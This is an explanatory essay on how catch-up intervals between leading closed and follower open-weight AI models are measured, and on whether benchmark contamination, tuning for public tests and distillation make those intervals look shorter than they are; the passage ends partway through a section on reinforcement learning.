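# Why AI catch-up intervals may look shorter than they really are

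## What is a catch-up interval, and why do people say it is shrinking?

A catch-up interval is the time between one artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the leader, showing a new capability and a rival, the follower, matching it. The same company can lead in mathematics while following in programming. Most of the measured cases concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, and then they or outside researchers test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Published figures suggest that catch-up intervals have fallen from more than a year to a few months since 2023.

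Nearly all of those figures compare closed models with open-weight models. People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Researchers usually treat the best closed model as the leader and the best open-weight model as the follower, because closed models have mostly held the top scores. But leading developers also release open-weight models, and followers also release closed ones. The catalogue of Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation whose figures dominate this debate, includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Max, a closed model from Alibaba, a Chinese company that more often follows than leads. The comparison also misses every case in which one closed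 developer catches up with another.

### The threshold clock

The usual way to time an interval is to put a clock on a score. Researchers pick a benchmark and a threshold on it, say half the questions right. The clock starts on the day a leader's model first passes the threshold and stops on the day a follower's model does. For a threshold s,

interval(s) = T_F(s) − T_L(s),

where T_L(s) is the date on which a leader first passed s and T_F(s) the date on which a follower did. A much better model passes several thresholds at once, so one release can start or stop several clocks. Some clocks are still running when researchers collect their data, and all that anyone knows about those intervals is a minimum.

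The best-known case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. If o1-preview was the first model to pass a given threshold and R1 was the first open-weight model to pass it, the catch-up interval for that threshold is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

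That figure covers only the thresholds R1 passed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, also dates the first capable open reasoning model to four months after o1-preview, but adds that R1 did not fully catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI on a combined score for tests of reasoning. DeepSeek closed that gap only with a revised R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months. The interval for the same leader is therefore 4.3 months if "matching" means passing some of its thresholds, or 8.5 months if it means equalling it overall.

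Measuring a catch-up interval also requires a rule for when it starts. OpenAI announced and released o1-preview on the same day, but for its successor, o3, Epoch AI records a first publication in December 2024 and a release in April 2025. Using the later date shortens any interval that starts with o3 by almost four months.

### Months, points and the direction of the question

A lag in months is how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best model is now. A score gap is the difference in points between their best models on the same date. Early in 2025, Epoch AI reported score gaps in *Models with downloadable weights currently lag behind the top-performing models*. OpenAI's o1 had beaten Phi-4, the best downloadable model of the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest problems of the MATH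 benchmark. After R1 was released, it trailed the best model, o3-mini, by 2 points on those MATH problems.

The lag and the score gap can move in opposite directions, because the gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's speed. If the leader gains one point a month and the follower is six months behind, the score gap is about six points. If the leader speeds up to two points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to eight points even though the lag has shrunk by a third. Someone who reports "the gap" without a unit could mean either change.

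Researchers can also measure catch-up backward or forward in time. The backward-looking measure is the age of the leader's model that the follower now equals, which researchers can calculate today because both models exist. The forward-looking measure is how long a follower will take to match today's leader, which researchers can't know until it happens. Both measure the same gap between models but assign it to different dates. For example, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 are the forward-looking interval for September 2024 and the backward-looking lag for January 2025.

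Governments and companies mostly want the forward-looking answer, because they want to know how long an advantage will last. They get the backward-looking one, which is a good substitute only while the pace of catching up holds steady. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, shows how misleading this substitute can be. He fitted a straight line to the backward-looking lag on one popular index and extended it, and it reached zero on the date in his title. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same provider and averaged them, the line was almost flat, at just under five months.

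### From many tests to one score

Lags vary widely from test to test. Epoch AI's earlier work found that the best open models trailed by 6 months on GPQA Diamond and by 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, gives the range in Epoch AI's 2024 report as 5 to 22 months. Estimating a general lag therefore requires putting many tests on one scale. Plain averages of percentages do this poorly, because the tests differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them.

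Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, deals with both problems. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance that the model succeeds at

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds about 73% of the time, and a model two units above it about 88%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once. (Versions in practical use often add a slope for each test, which records how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones.)

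The formula works even when some results are missing. In one hypothetical example, model A scores 80% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. These scores put A's ability about 1.4 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, and B's ability exactly at the hard test's difficulty. B's ability is therefore 1 unit higher than A's, and the formula predicts that B would score about 92% on the easy test.

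The formula uses only the difference between θ and δ, so the zero point and the size of a unit are set by convention. The curve flattens towards both ends, so a rise from 50% to 52% is worth 0.08 units of ability, while a rise from 95% to 97% is worth more than six times as much. This is a reason to be careful with a gap of 2 percentage points near the top of a test. The formula is convenient, but it reduces each model to a single ability number. If a developer trained its model on tasks closely resembling the test, the extra points count as ability.

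### Epoch AI's study of May 2026

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method of this kind to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. In the May 2026 edition, the first version of GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 158. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used the index in May for *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and much of the answer depends on their procedure.

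They calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by that day, then looked back for the latest date on which the top-scoring model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

Edwards and Emberson used bootstrapping to decide whether the older leader was "not significantly better" than the open-weight model. They drew new sets of benchmark scores at random from the full set, with replacement, and refitted the index to each new set. They compared the two models within each set, so a draw that happened to raise both did not favour either. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws, they treated it as having plausibly caught up.

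This rule is generous, because a follower that loses nineteen draws out of twenty still counts as level. The less certain the scores are, the more easily a weaker model wins one draw in twenty, so noise alone shortens the measured lag. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher than the score of the model it was catching, the average lag for the same models rose to six months.

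When the lag is counted daily, a single release can change it sharply, as Epoch AI's table shows. On 19 April 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 and GLM-5.1, from its competitor Z.ai, scored 149.9. Both were just short of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Going by scores alone, the lag dropped in one day from over eight months to closer to five, then grew by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release. An average over 148 days therefore depends a good deal on when such releases fall.

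Over the same period, the average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, even though the measured lag is four months. Part of the difference comes from the generous matching rule, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. Another part comes from the look-back, which dates a match to the last day before a better model appeared. K2.6 beat GPT-5 but fell short of Gemini 3 Pro, so the strict count measures its lag from Gemini 3 Pro's release rather than from GPT-5's much earlier release.

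Comparing point gaps across editions of the index is also unreliable. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a gap of around 7 points and said it was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why their estimate may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on held-out benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

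### The claim that the interval is shrinking

People who say that followers are catching up faster usually compare two cases. In the first, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on 23 July 2024. That November, TIME cited a 2024 Epoch AI study in reporting that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The second case is the 4.3-month interval between o1-preview and R1. The table compares these with the other intervals that Cloutier and colleagues measured.

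| Leader's model | Follower's model | Interval | What counts as matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 16 months | Epoch AI's 2024 comparison |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 months | thresholds that both models passed |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | revised DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | combined score of Cloutier and colleagues |
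| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months | combined score of Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months | combined score of Cloutier and colleagues |

The usual comparison, from 16 months to 4.3, makes the fall look about as steep as the evidence allows. The 16 months is the interval for one pair of models, and Ben Cottier, who led Epoch AI's 2024 study, told TIME that the general lag was about one year. The 4.3 months comes from the more lenient of two ways of matching o1-preview, and the stricter one gives 8.5 months. The interval falls by nearly three quarters if it went from 16 months to 4.3, but by less than a third if it went from 12 to 8.5. Both comparisons show a decline, but it would be hard to make a confident forecast from either.

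Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest version of the claim. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and "agentic" models, which carry out long tasks with tools) and choose new benchmarks for each because, they argue, developers use up the old ones. They write that in each era open models took half as long as in the one before to catch the first closed model, with 8.5 months for the reasoning era and 4.8 for the agentic era. But the 4.8 depends on taking Claude Opus 4.5 as the model to catch. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. Six months is still less than 8.5, but it is well over half, so the pattern of halving, which rests on only three eras, would not hold for the last one.

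Some other observers agree that the interval is shrinking. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 465* in July that the distance between the closed frontier and openly available models was shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, plots a lag that peaked near 10 months around December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. Interconnects, a newsletter whose author strongly favours open models, instead reports a steady gap of about six months. The later readings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, go up as well as down.

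### Why the length matters

The catch-up interval limits how long a leading project could exploit a commercial, military or scientific advantage that nobody else has. It is also the time others have to prepare. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats the gap in hacking skill between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In September 2026 the interval's length became part of an argument about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, above all China. If they slow by more, the others pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy who quotes the passage in the newsletter ChinaTalk, asked people in Washington how large a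 lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Overestimating the lead would be more dangerous than underestimating it, but by Amodei's reasoning, a lead measured at four months that is really eight would give policymakers twice as much room to slow down as they believe they have.

### Level and trend

An error in measuring the interval can do two different kinds of damage. It can make the interval look too short at every date, which distorts the level. Or it can make the interval look shorter and shorter over time when the truth is changing less, which distorts the trend. Write the measured interval as

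M(t) = L(t) − e(t),

where L(t) is the true interval at time t and e(t) is the number of months by which the measurement falls short. If e stays constant, M and L rise and fall by exactly the same number of months. Suppose every published figure is four months too short. The fall from 16.3 months (GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, by release dates) to 4.3 months becomes a fall from 20.3 to 8.3. Followers are then a good deal further behind than people think, and they have still gained twelve months. An error that takes a constant share works in a similar way: if every measured interval is half the true one, the true fall runs from 32.6 months to 8.6, and the percentage decline is unchanged.

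Only a growing error can create a false shrinking trend. If the true interval had stayed at ten months while the error grew from two months to six, the published figure would have halved from eight months to four. An error that got smaller over time would hide some real shortening of the interval.

Evidence that followers tune for public benchmarks or learn from the leader's outputs is reason to revise measured catch-up intervals upward, but it changes the trend only if these practices distort scores more than they used to. For the whole fall between the two usual endpoints to be an illusion, the error would have to have grown by twelve months between the releases of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and R1 in January 2025. If we use the stricter catch-up interval of 8.5 months for o1-preview instead of 4.3, the error would have to have grown by nearly eight months by May 2025.

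## Do followers look closer because they train for public tests?

A benchmark score reflects a model's ability, but also how well its developer has prepared it for that particular test. Benchmark tuning means choosing data, training or settings to raise scores on particular tests. It shortens the measured lag only when it raises the follower's score by more than the leader's. Suppose the leader gains v points a month on some test and the follower is really L months behind. If tuning adds b_F points to the follower's score and b_L points to the leader's, the measured lag is

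M = L − (b_F − b_L) / v.

If the leader gains two points a month, and tuning for the test has added ten points to the follower's score and six to the leader's, the follower looks two months closer than it is. The measured lag is correct if tuning adds the same number of points to both scores, and too long if it adds more to the leader's. Evidence that followers tune for tests is therefore weak evidence that the measured lag is too short, unless there is also evidence that leaders tune less.

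### How a score can rise without the ability

Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people copy and discuss benchmark questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for it by cutting well-known mathematics questions short and having Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models continue them. Given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. Given only 40%, it did so in 39.2%. It also reached the right answer 63.8% of the time when the last fifth of the question was missing. A model that had never seen these questions could guess some of the endings, but hardly that many word for word.

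Contamination helps followers more than leaders even if all developers are equally careless, because followers train later. A test may be only a few months old when a leader first passes a threshold on it. By the time a follower passes the same threshold, people have had longer to post the questions and worked solutions online.

A developer can also raise a score without training on the test questions. In hill-climbing, it trains several versions of a model, runs each on the same benchmark, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. Some of the gain is real and some is luck. Suppose ten versions would each average 80% in the long run on a 200-question test. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the best of the ten would on average score a little over 84%. If the leader gains one point a month on that test, the luck equals about four months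 of progress. The true figure would be lower because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, but a developer can repeat the selection many times. According to the company Gradient, Epoch AI offers hill-climbing as a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on held-out tests than on public ones.

Training on tasks that resemble the test is harder to judge, because it may also teach something useful. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training mixture came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The shares were 0%, 30% and 70%. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy without Arena data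 won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy 42.7% and the 70% copy 49.9%. The Arena data did not improve the copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

LMArena replied that a fixed set of 500 questions with a machine judge can't show what would happen on its live leaderboard, where people vote. That is a fair limit on the result. The model may also have really improved at answering the sort of question Arena users ask, which MMLU would not measure. DeepSeek's training of its V4 models is hard to interpret for the same reason. The company trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then merged them into one. Those areas all have famous benchmarks, but customers want the skills too. Only the part of a gain that doesn't carry over to other tasks of the same kind makes the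 follower look closer than it is.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, point out that developers now establish how good their models are mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight results on selected benchmarks. A follower that runs thirty tests and publishes the fifteen on which it did best will look closer to the leader than it is, even if every number is accurate. This selection affects any comparison that relies on developers' own figures, but not tests that an outsider chooses and runs.

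### Many private variants and one public score

Chatbot Arena gives an example of selection on the leaderboard itself. The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j),

where π is a model's strength. This is the curve of item response theory again, with a rival model in place of a test question and π equal to e^θ. The method assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate of a model's strength. Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants at once and publishing only the best. Every rating contains some chance, so the highest of several is on average too high.

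The size of the overestimate is disputed. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* dismisses both figures because they come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how widely the variants differed. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. On the site's scale, a 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of decided votes, and an 11-point advantage less than 52%.

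Singh and colleagues also tested this on LMArena itself. They entered two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the error margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that keeps the higher rating benefits from the noise until enough new votes average it out. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Picking the better of those two is partly a real improvement, as LMArena argues, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

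Meta went furthest in testing private variants. Singh and colleagues counted 27 on the main leaderboard before Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Meta's announcement, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog, gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, but The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth when LMArena corrected for length and formatting, which suggests that part of its appeal lay in presentation. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of 101 at release on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anyone who timed Meta's catch-up by the Arena would have concluded that Meta had almost caught up. LMArena later adopted a policy of listing only generally available models on the leaderboard (LMArena, 2025).

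But only part of the Arena affair suggests that followers look closer than they are. Google had ten private variants in the same months, nearly all versions of its closed Gemini models. Singh and colleagues estimate that developers of closed models received 61.4% of all the Arena's data, which they could then use for training. LMArena objected that open models account for 40.9%, not the paper's figure of about 9%. But the 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to almost 39%, close to LMArena's figure. Apart from Meta, the companies in the best position to tune for the Arena were mostly leaders, and their advantage would make followers look further behind.

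### Public and held-out tests side by side

The most direct way to look for tuning is to measure the lag separately on public and held-out benchmarks. The team that runs WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, did this in May 2026 with 17 benchmarks and about 110 datapoints. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight held-out ones.

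The team used the threshold clock, with thresholds at every 5% on most benchmarks, and dated each interval by the open-weight model's release. They counted each pair of models once per benchmark, even if it appeared at several thresholds. They drew a smoothed curve for each group of benchmarks.

Few benchmarks have tested every important model. If nobody ran a strong open-weight model on a test, the measured interval may end too late, and if nobody ran a strong closed model, it may start too late. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether a missing model would probably have changed the interval substantially, and rejected the datapoint if so. It also wrote nearly all the code. The researchers published its reasons, checked some of the data themselves and overruled it in several cases, each time to accept a datapoint it had rejected. The exact levels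 therefore depend on a language model's guesses about how untested models would have scored. Errors that affected both groups equally would not change the difference between them, but nobody has checked whether they did.

In both sets of benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Because the sets don't overlap, the team takes the agreement as a sign that the pattern is real, but doesn't call it proof. The result was much the same from July 2024 onwards when they counted only Chinese open-weight models.

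The researchers suspect that the groups differ because developers of open-weight models fail to filter all the test questions out of their training data, train to the test, or both. They think held-out tests are probably affected too, though less, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to contain. If so, even the figure of 8 to 10 months is too short.

However, the held-out tests are not all fully hidden. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles passed through companies' own services whenever their models took the test. This exposure could raise closed models' scores and so lengthen the lag on held-out tests. Faults in the outside services that host open-weight models could also lengthen it. For several public benchmarks, the scores come from the developers. About 70% of the scores for GSM8K,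 a set of school mathematics problems, come from technical reports, which gives developers plenty of room to choose favourable settings.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured twice

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with leading closed models on 22 tests. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests where both had scores, and was less than two points behind on several others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), interpreted the report's results as placing V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. CAISI's own tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

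CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which removes the suspicion that it picked tests to suit a conclusion, though some observers doubt its impartiality towards Chinese companies. It used item response theory, fitted to individual tasks, to combine the results into a rating for each model. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The table gives some of the benchmark scores behind these ratings.

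| CAISI's test | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | no | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | no | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | no | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | no | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | yes, partly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
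| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 Pro is one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, where CAISI's figure for V4 Pro matches the one DeepSeek published. It is 17 and 16 points behind on the two held-out tests, but slightly ahead on three mathematics contests that CAISI also used. Most of the difference between the two verdicts therefore comes from ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, so those tests affect V4 Pro's rating far more than any one mathematics contest.

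DeepSeek's own estimate is also more modest than CAISI's summary suggests. The company wrote that V4 Pro trails the best models by about 3 to 6 months. It based this on reasoning tests, in which V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an internal test of agent work, DeepSeek placed the model above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore differ by two to five months, not the six months between "two months old" and "eight months old".

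Part of the effect comes from how a test is run, not from whether its questions are secret. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI measured 74% and 79% on the same 500 problems. DeepSeek ran its model in its own software, with up to 500 steps per problem. CAISI gave every model the same software and a fixed budget, and it warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than those others report. Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower in CAISI's test and V4 Pro nearly seven points lower, as one would expect if DeepSeek had fitted its settings to its model. That is reasonable for a company to do, but it helps a follower pass thresholds on tests it runs itself.

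### What else differs between public and held-out tests

A longer lag on held-out tests doesn't directly measure tuning to public tests, because the two kinds of test differ in more than secrecy. Held-out tests may be harder, or cover skills that leaders developed earlier. All three benchmarks in the WeirdML team's "reasoning" category are held out, and that category had the longest lag of the four categories, so the data can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject.

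CAISI's hacking test better shows how much a test's subject can matter. CAISI built it from 285 difficult exercises on a training platform that Arizona State University runs, and doesn't class it as held out. V4 Pro still scored 14 points below Opus 4.6, nearly as far behind as on the secret tests. Secrecy can't explain that gap, but DeepSeek may have put less work into hacking, or may have left the test out of its report because the result was poor.

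V4 Pro is also far behind on some public tests in DeepSeek's own table. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for short facts, it scored 57.9%, against 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek says larger models retain more knowledge, so this gap may depend more on model size than on preparation for the test. On Apex, a set of difficult maths problems, V4 Pro scored 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.9%. These gaps suggest that publishing a test's questions is not enough to let a follower catch up.

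Other results suggest that some of the catching up is real. DeepSeek also tested V4 Pro on problems from the February 2026 round of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament. It scored 95.2%, and the three closed models in the comparison scored between 94.7% and 97.7%. V4 Pro came out about two months after the tournament, so the problems had little time to spread into its training data. Scores this close to the maximum can't show a large gap between models, but they show that V4 Pro is good at contest mathematics, including problems it is unlikely to have seen.

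Software engineering offers the closest comparison between a public and a private test. On the public SWE-bench Pro, V4 Pro scored 55.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 57.3% in DeepSeek's table, a gap of about two points. On CAISI's private PortBench, they scored 44% and 60%, a gap of sixteen points. This fits the idea that followers tune more for public tests, but we can't tell how much of the extra fourteen points tuning explains. The tasks differ, since PortBench involves translating whole programs and SWE-bench Pro involves repairing faults, and DeepSeek chose its own model's settings on the public test.

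### Leaders tune too

Leaders also train on public web text and want good scores to announce. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) presents evidence against the company's own models as well as its rivals', and reports an audit that led OpenAI to stop publishing scores on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source software projects. The model must repair each fault, and a repair counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 from problems that software engineers had judged fair.

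The auditors gave GPT-5 each problem and its official solution. Over 15 rounds, it tried different ways of getting GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details they could only have learned in training. Another model judged how much each answer gave away, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not leaked the details itself, and people read the most serious cases. For certain tasks, every model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI also found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it.

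The auditors also reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these extremely difficult or impossible, usually because the hidden tests rejected correct repairs or required things the description never mentioned. One test required a specific function name that the instructions never gave. These flawed problems make up about 82 of the full set of 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

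A ceiling like this can make a follower look level with the leader even if the follower did no tuning for the test. Four of the six models in DeepSeek's comparison, two closed and two open-weight, scored between 80.2% and 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. If the leader can hardly improve because the remaining problems are broken, a follower's measured lag drops almost to nothing once it reaches the same ceiling.

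The audit covers three leaders and no follower. It shows that b_L is above zero on this benchmark, which rules out the simple story that only followers cheat, but it does not estimate b_F − b_L. The Qwen experiment has the reverse limitation, since it found heavy contamination in one follower's models on one kind of test. Answering the question properly would require running the same probe on leaders and followers, with the same benchmark and at the same date.

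OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In DeepSeek's table two months later, two open-weight models had the highest scores on it, Kimi K2.6 with 58.6% and GLM-5.1 with 58.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 57.7%. OpenAI later reported that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro in eight months, and it has audited that benchmark too.

### Has the difference grown since 2023?

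Today's difference between public and held-out tests gives a rough idea of how much tuning could have shortened the intervals. The midpoints of the WeirdML team's ranges are five months for public tests and nine for held-out ones. If tuning accounts for all four months of that difference, and there was no such difference in 2023, tuning would explain a third of the twelve-month fall from GPT-4's interval to o1-preview's 4.3 months. The other eight months would be real shortening. With the more cautious endpoints of 12 and 8.5 months, the fall is only 3.5 months, and a four-month effect from tuning would account for all of it.

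Neither assumption is safe, because some of the four months comes from differences in subject and difficulty, and any tuning for held-out tests would make the true effect larger than four months. There is also no good figure for 2023, because the WeirdML team's scores from 2023 and 2024 come partly from developers. The team included MMLU, a public test with largely self-reported scores, mainly to cover the early period.

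The limited evidence on change over time doesn't suggest a large increase in this effect up to January 2025. The team found essentially the same trend in the lag on public and held-out tests. If tuning for public tests had produced most of the fall, the lag on held-out tests should have fallen much less. The Qwen researchers found similar signs of memorised questions in the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models, so contamination in this one family did not obviously get worse between generations.

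Tuning for public tests may be becoming less useful to followers. Interconnects argues that developers are moving on from coding to fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data needed for hill-climbing is more private. Huge amounts of code, by contrast, are on public websites. If tests also move into these fields, b_F will shrink relative to b_L, and the measured lag will lengthen even if followers are no further behind than before.

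## How much of the catching up depends on the leader's own outputs?

Followers also learn directly from leaders through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller versions that cost less to run. When a follower distils a leader's model, the leader's outputs help it catch up faster.

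### From matching probabilities to buying text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original method in 2015. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token i a score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T, the temperature, is 1 in ordinary use, and a higher value evens out the probabilities. The student reads the same text as the teacher and adjusts its own probabilities q_i to make this loss as small as possible:

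loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i.

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives them probabilities of 95%, 5% and less than 1%. At a temperature of 4, it gives them 57%, 27% and 16%, so the student can also learn which of the rejected tokens came close. Ordinary training text doesn't provide this information because it contains only the token that somebody wrote.

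Customers of a paid service can't copy a model this way, because they don't see the full list of probabilities. They get finished text, in which each token is one draw from that list. A student that trains on the text minimises −log q_x, where x is the token drawn. Averaged over many draws, this equals the loss above at a temperature of 1. A follower with enough text is therefore training towards the same result, but it needs far more text than it would if it could see the probabilities. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that "synthetic data" is a better name for the practice.

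A follower can get more than answers from a leader's model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists four uses. The model can write new training problems and solutions, spell out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, or grade attempts by the follower's model. Grading matters most for tasks that no simple program can check. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a strong model to judge whether a large program has been translated into another language without breaking a feature. Many American developers now hide their models' full reasoning, partly to make distillation harder.

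### Why the follower still has to practise

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker gives each attempt x a reward R(x), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The direction of improvement is the average, over the model's own attempts, of

R(x) · ∇ log q(x),

where ∇ log q(x) is the change to the parameters that most increases the probability of x. The average comes out right only if the student wrote the attempts. To use a teacher's attempts instead, the developer would have to multiply each one by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the student's probability of writing it to the teacher's. If the student finds each token just 1% less likely than the teacher does, the ratio for an attempt of 1,000 tokens is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the attempt counts for almost nothing.

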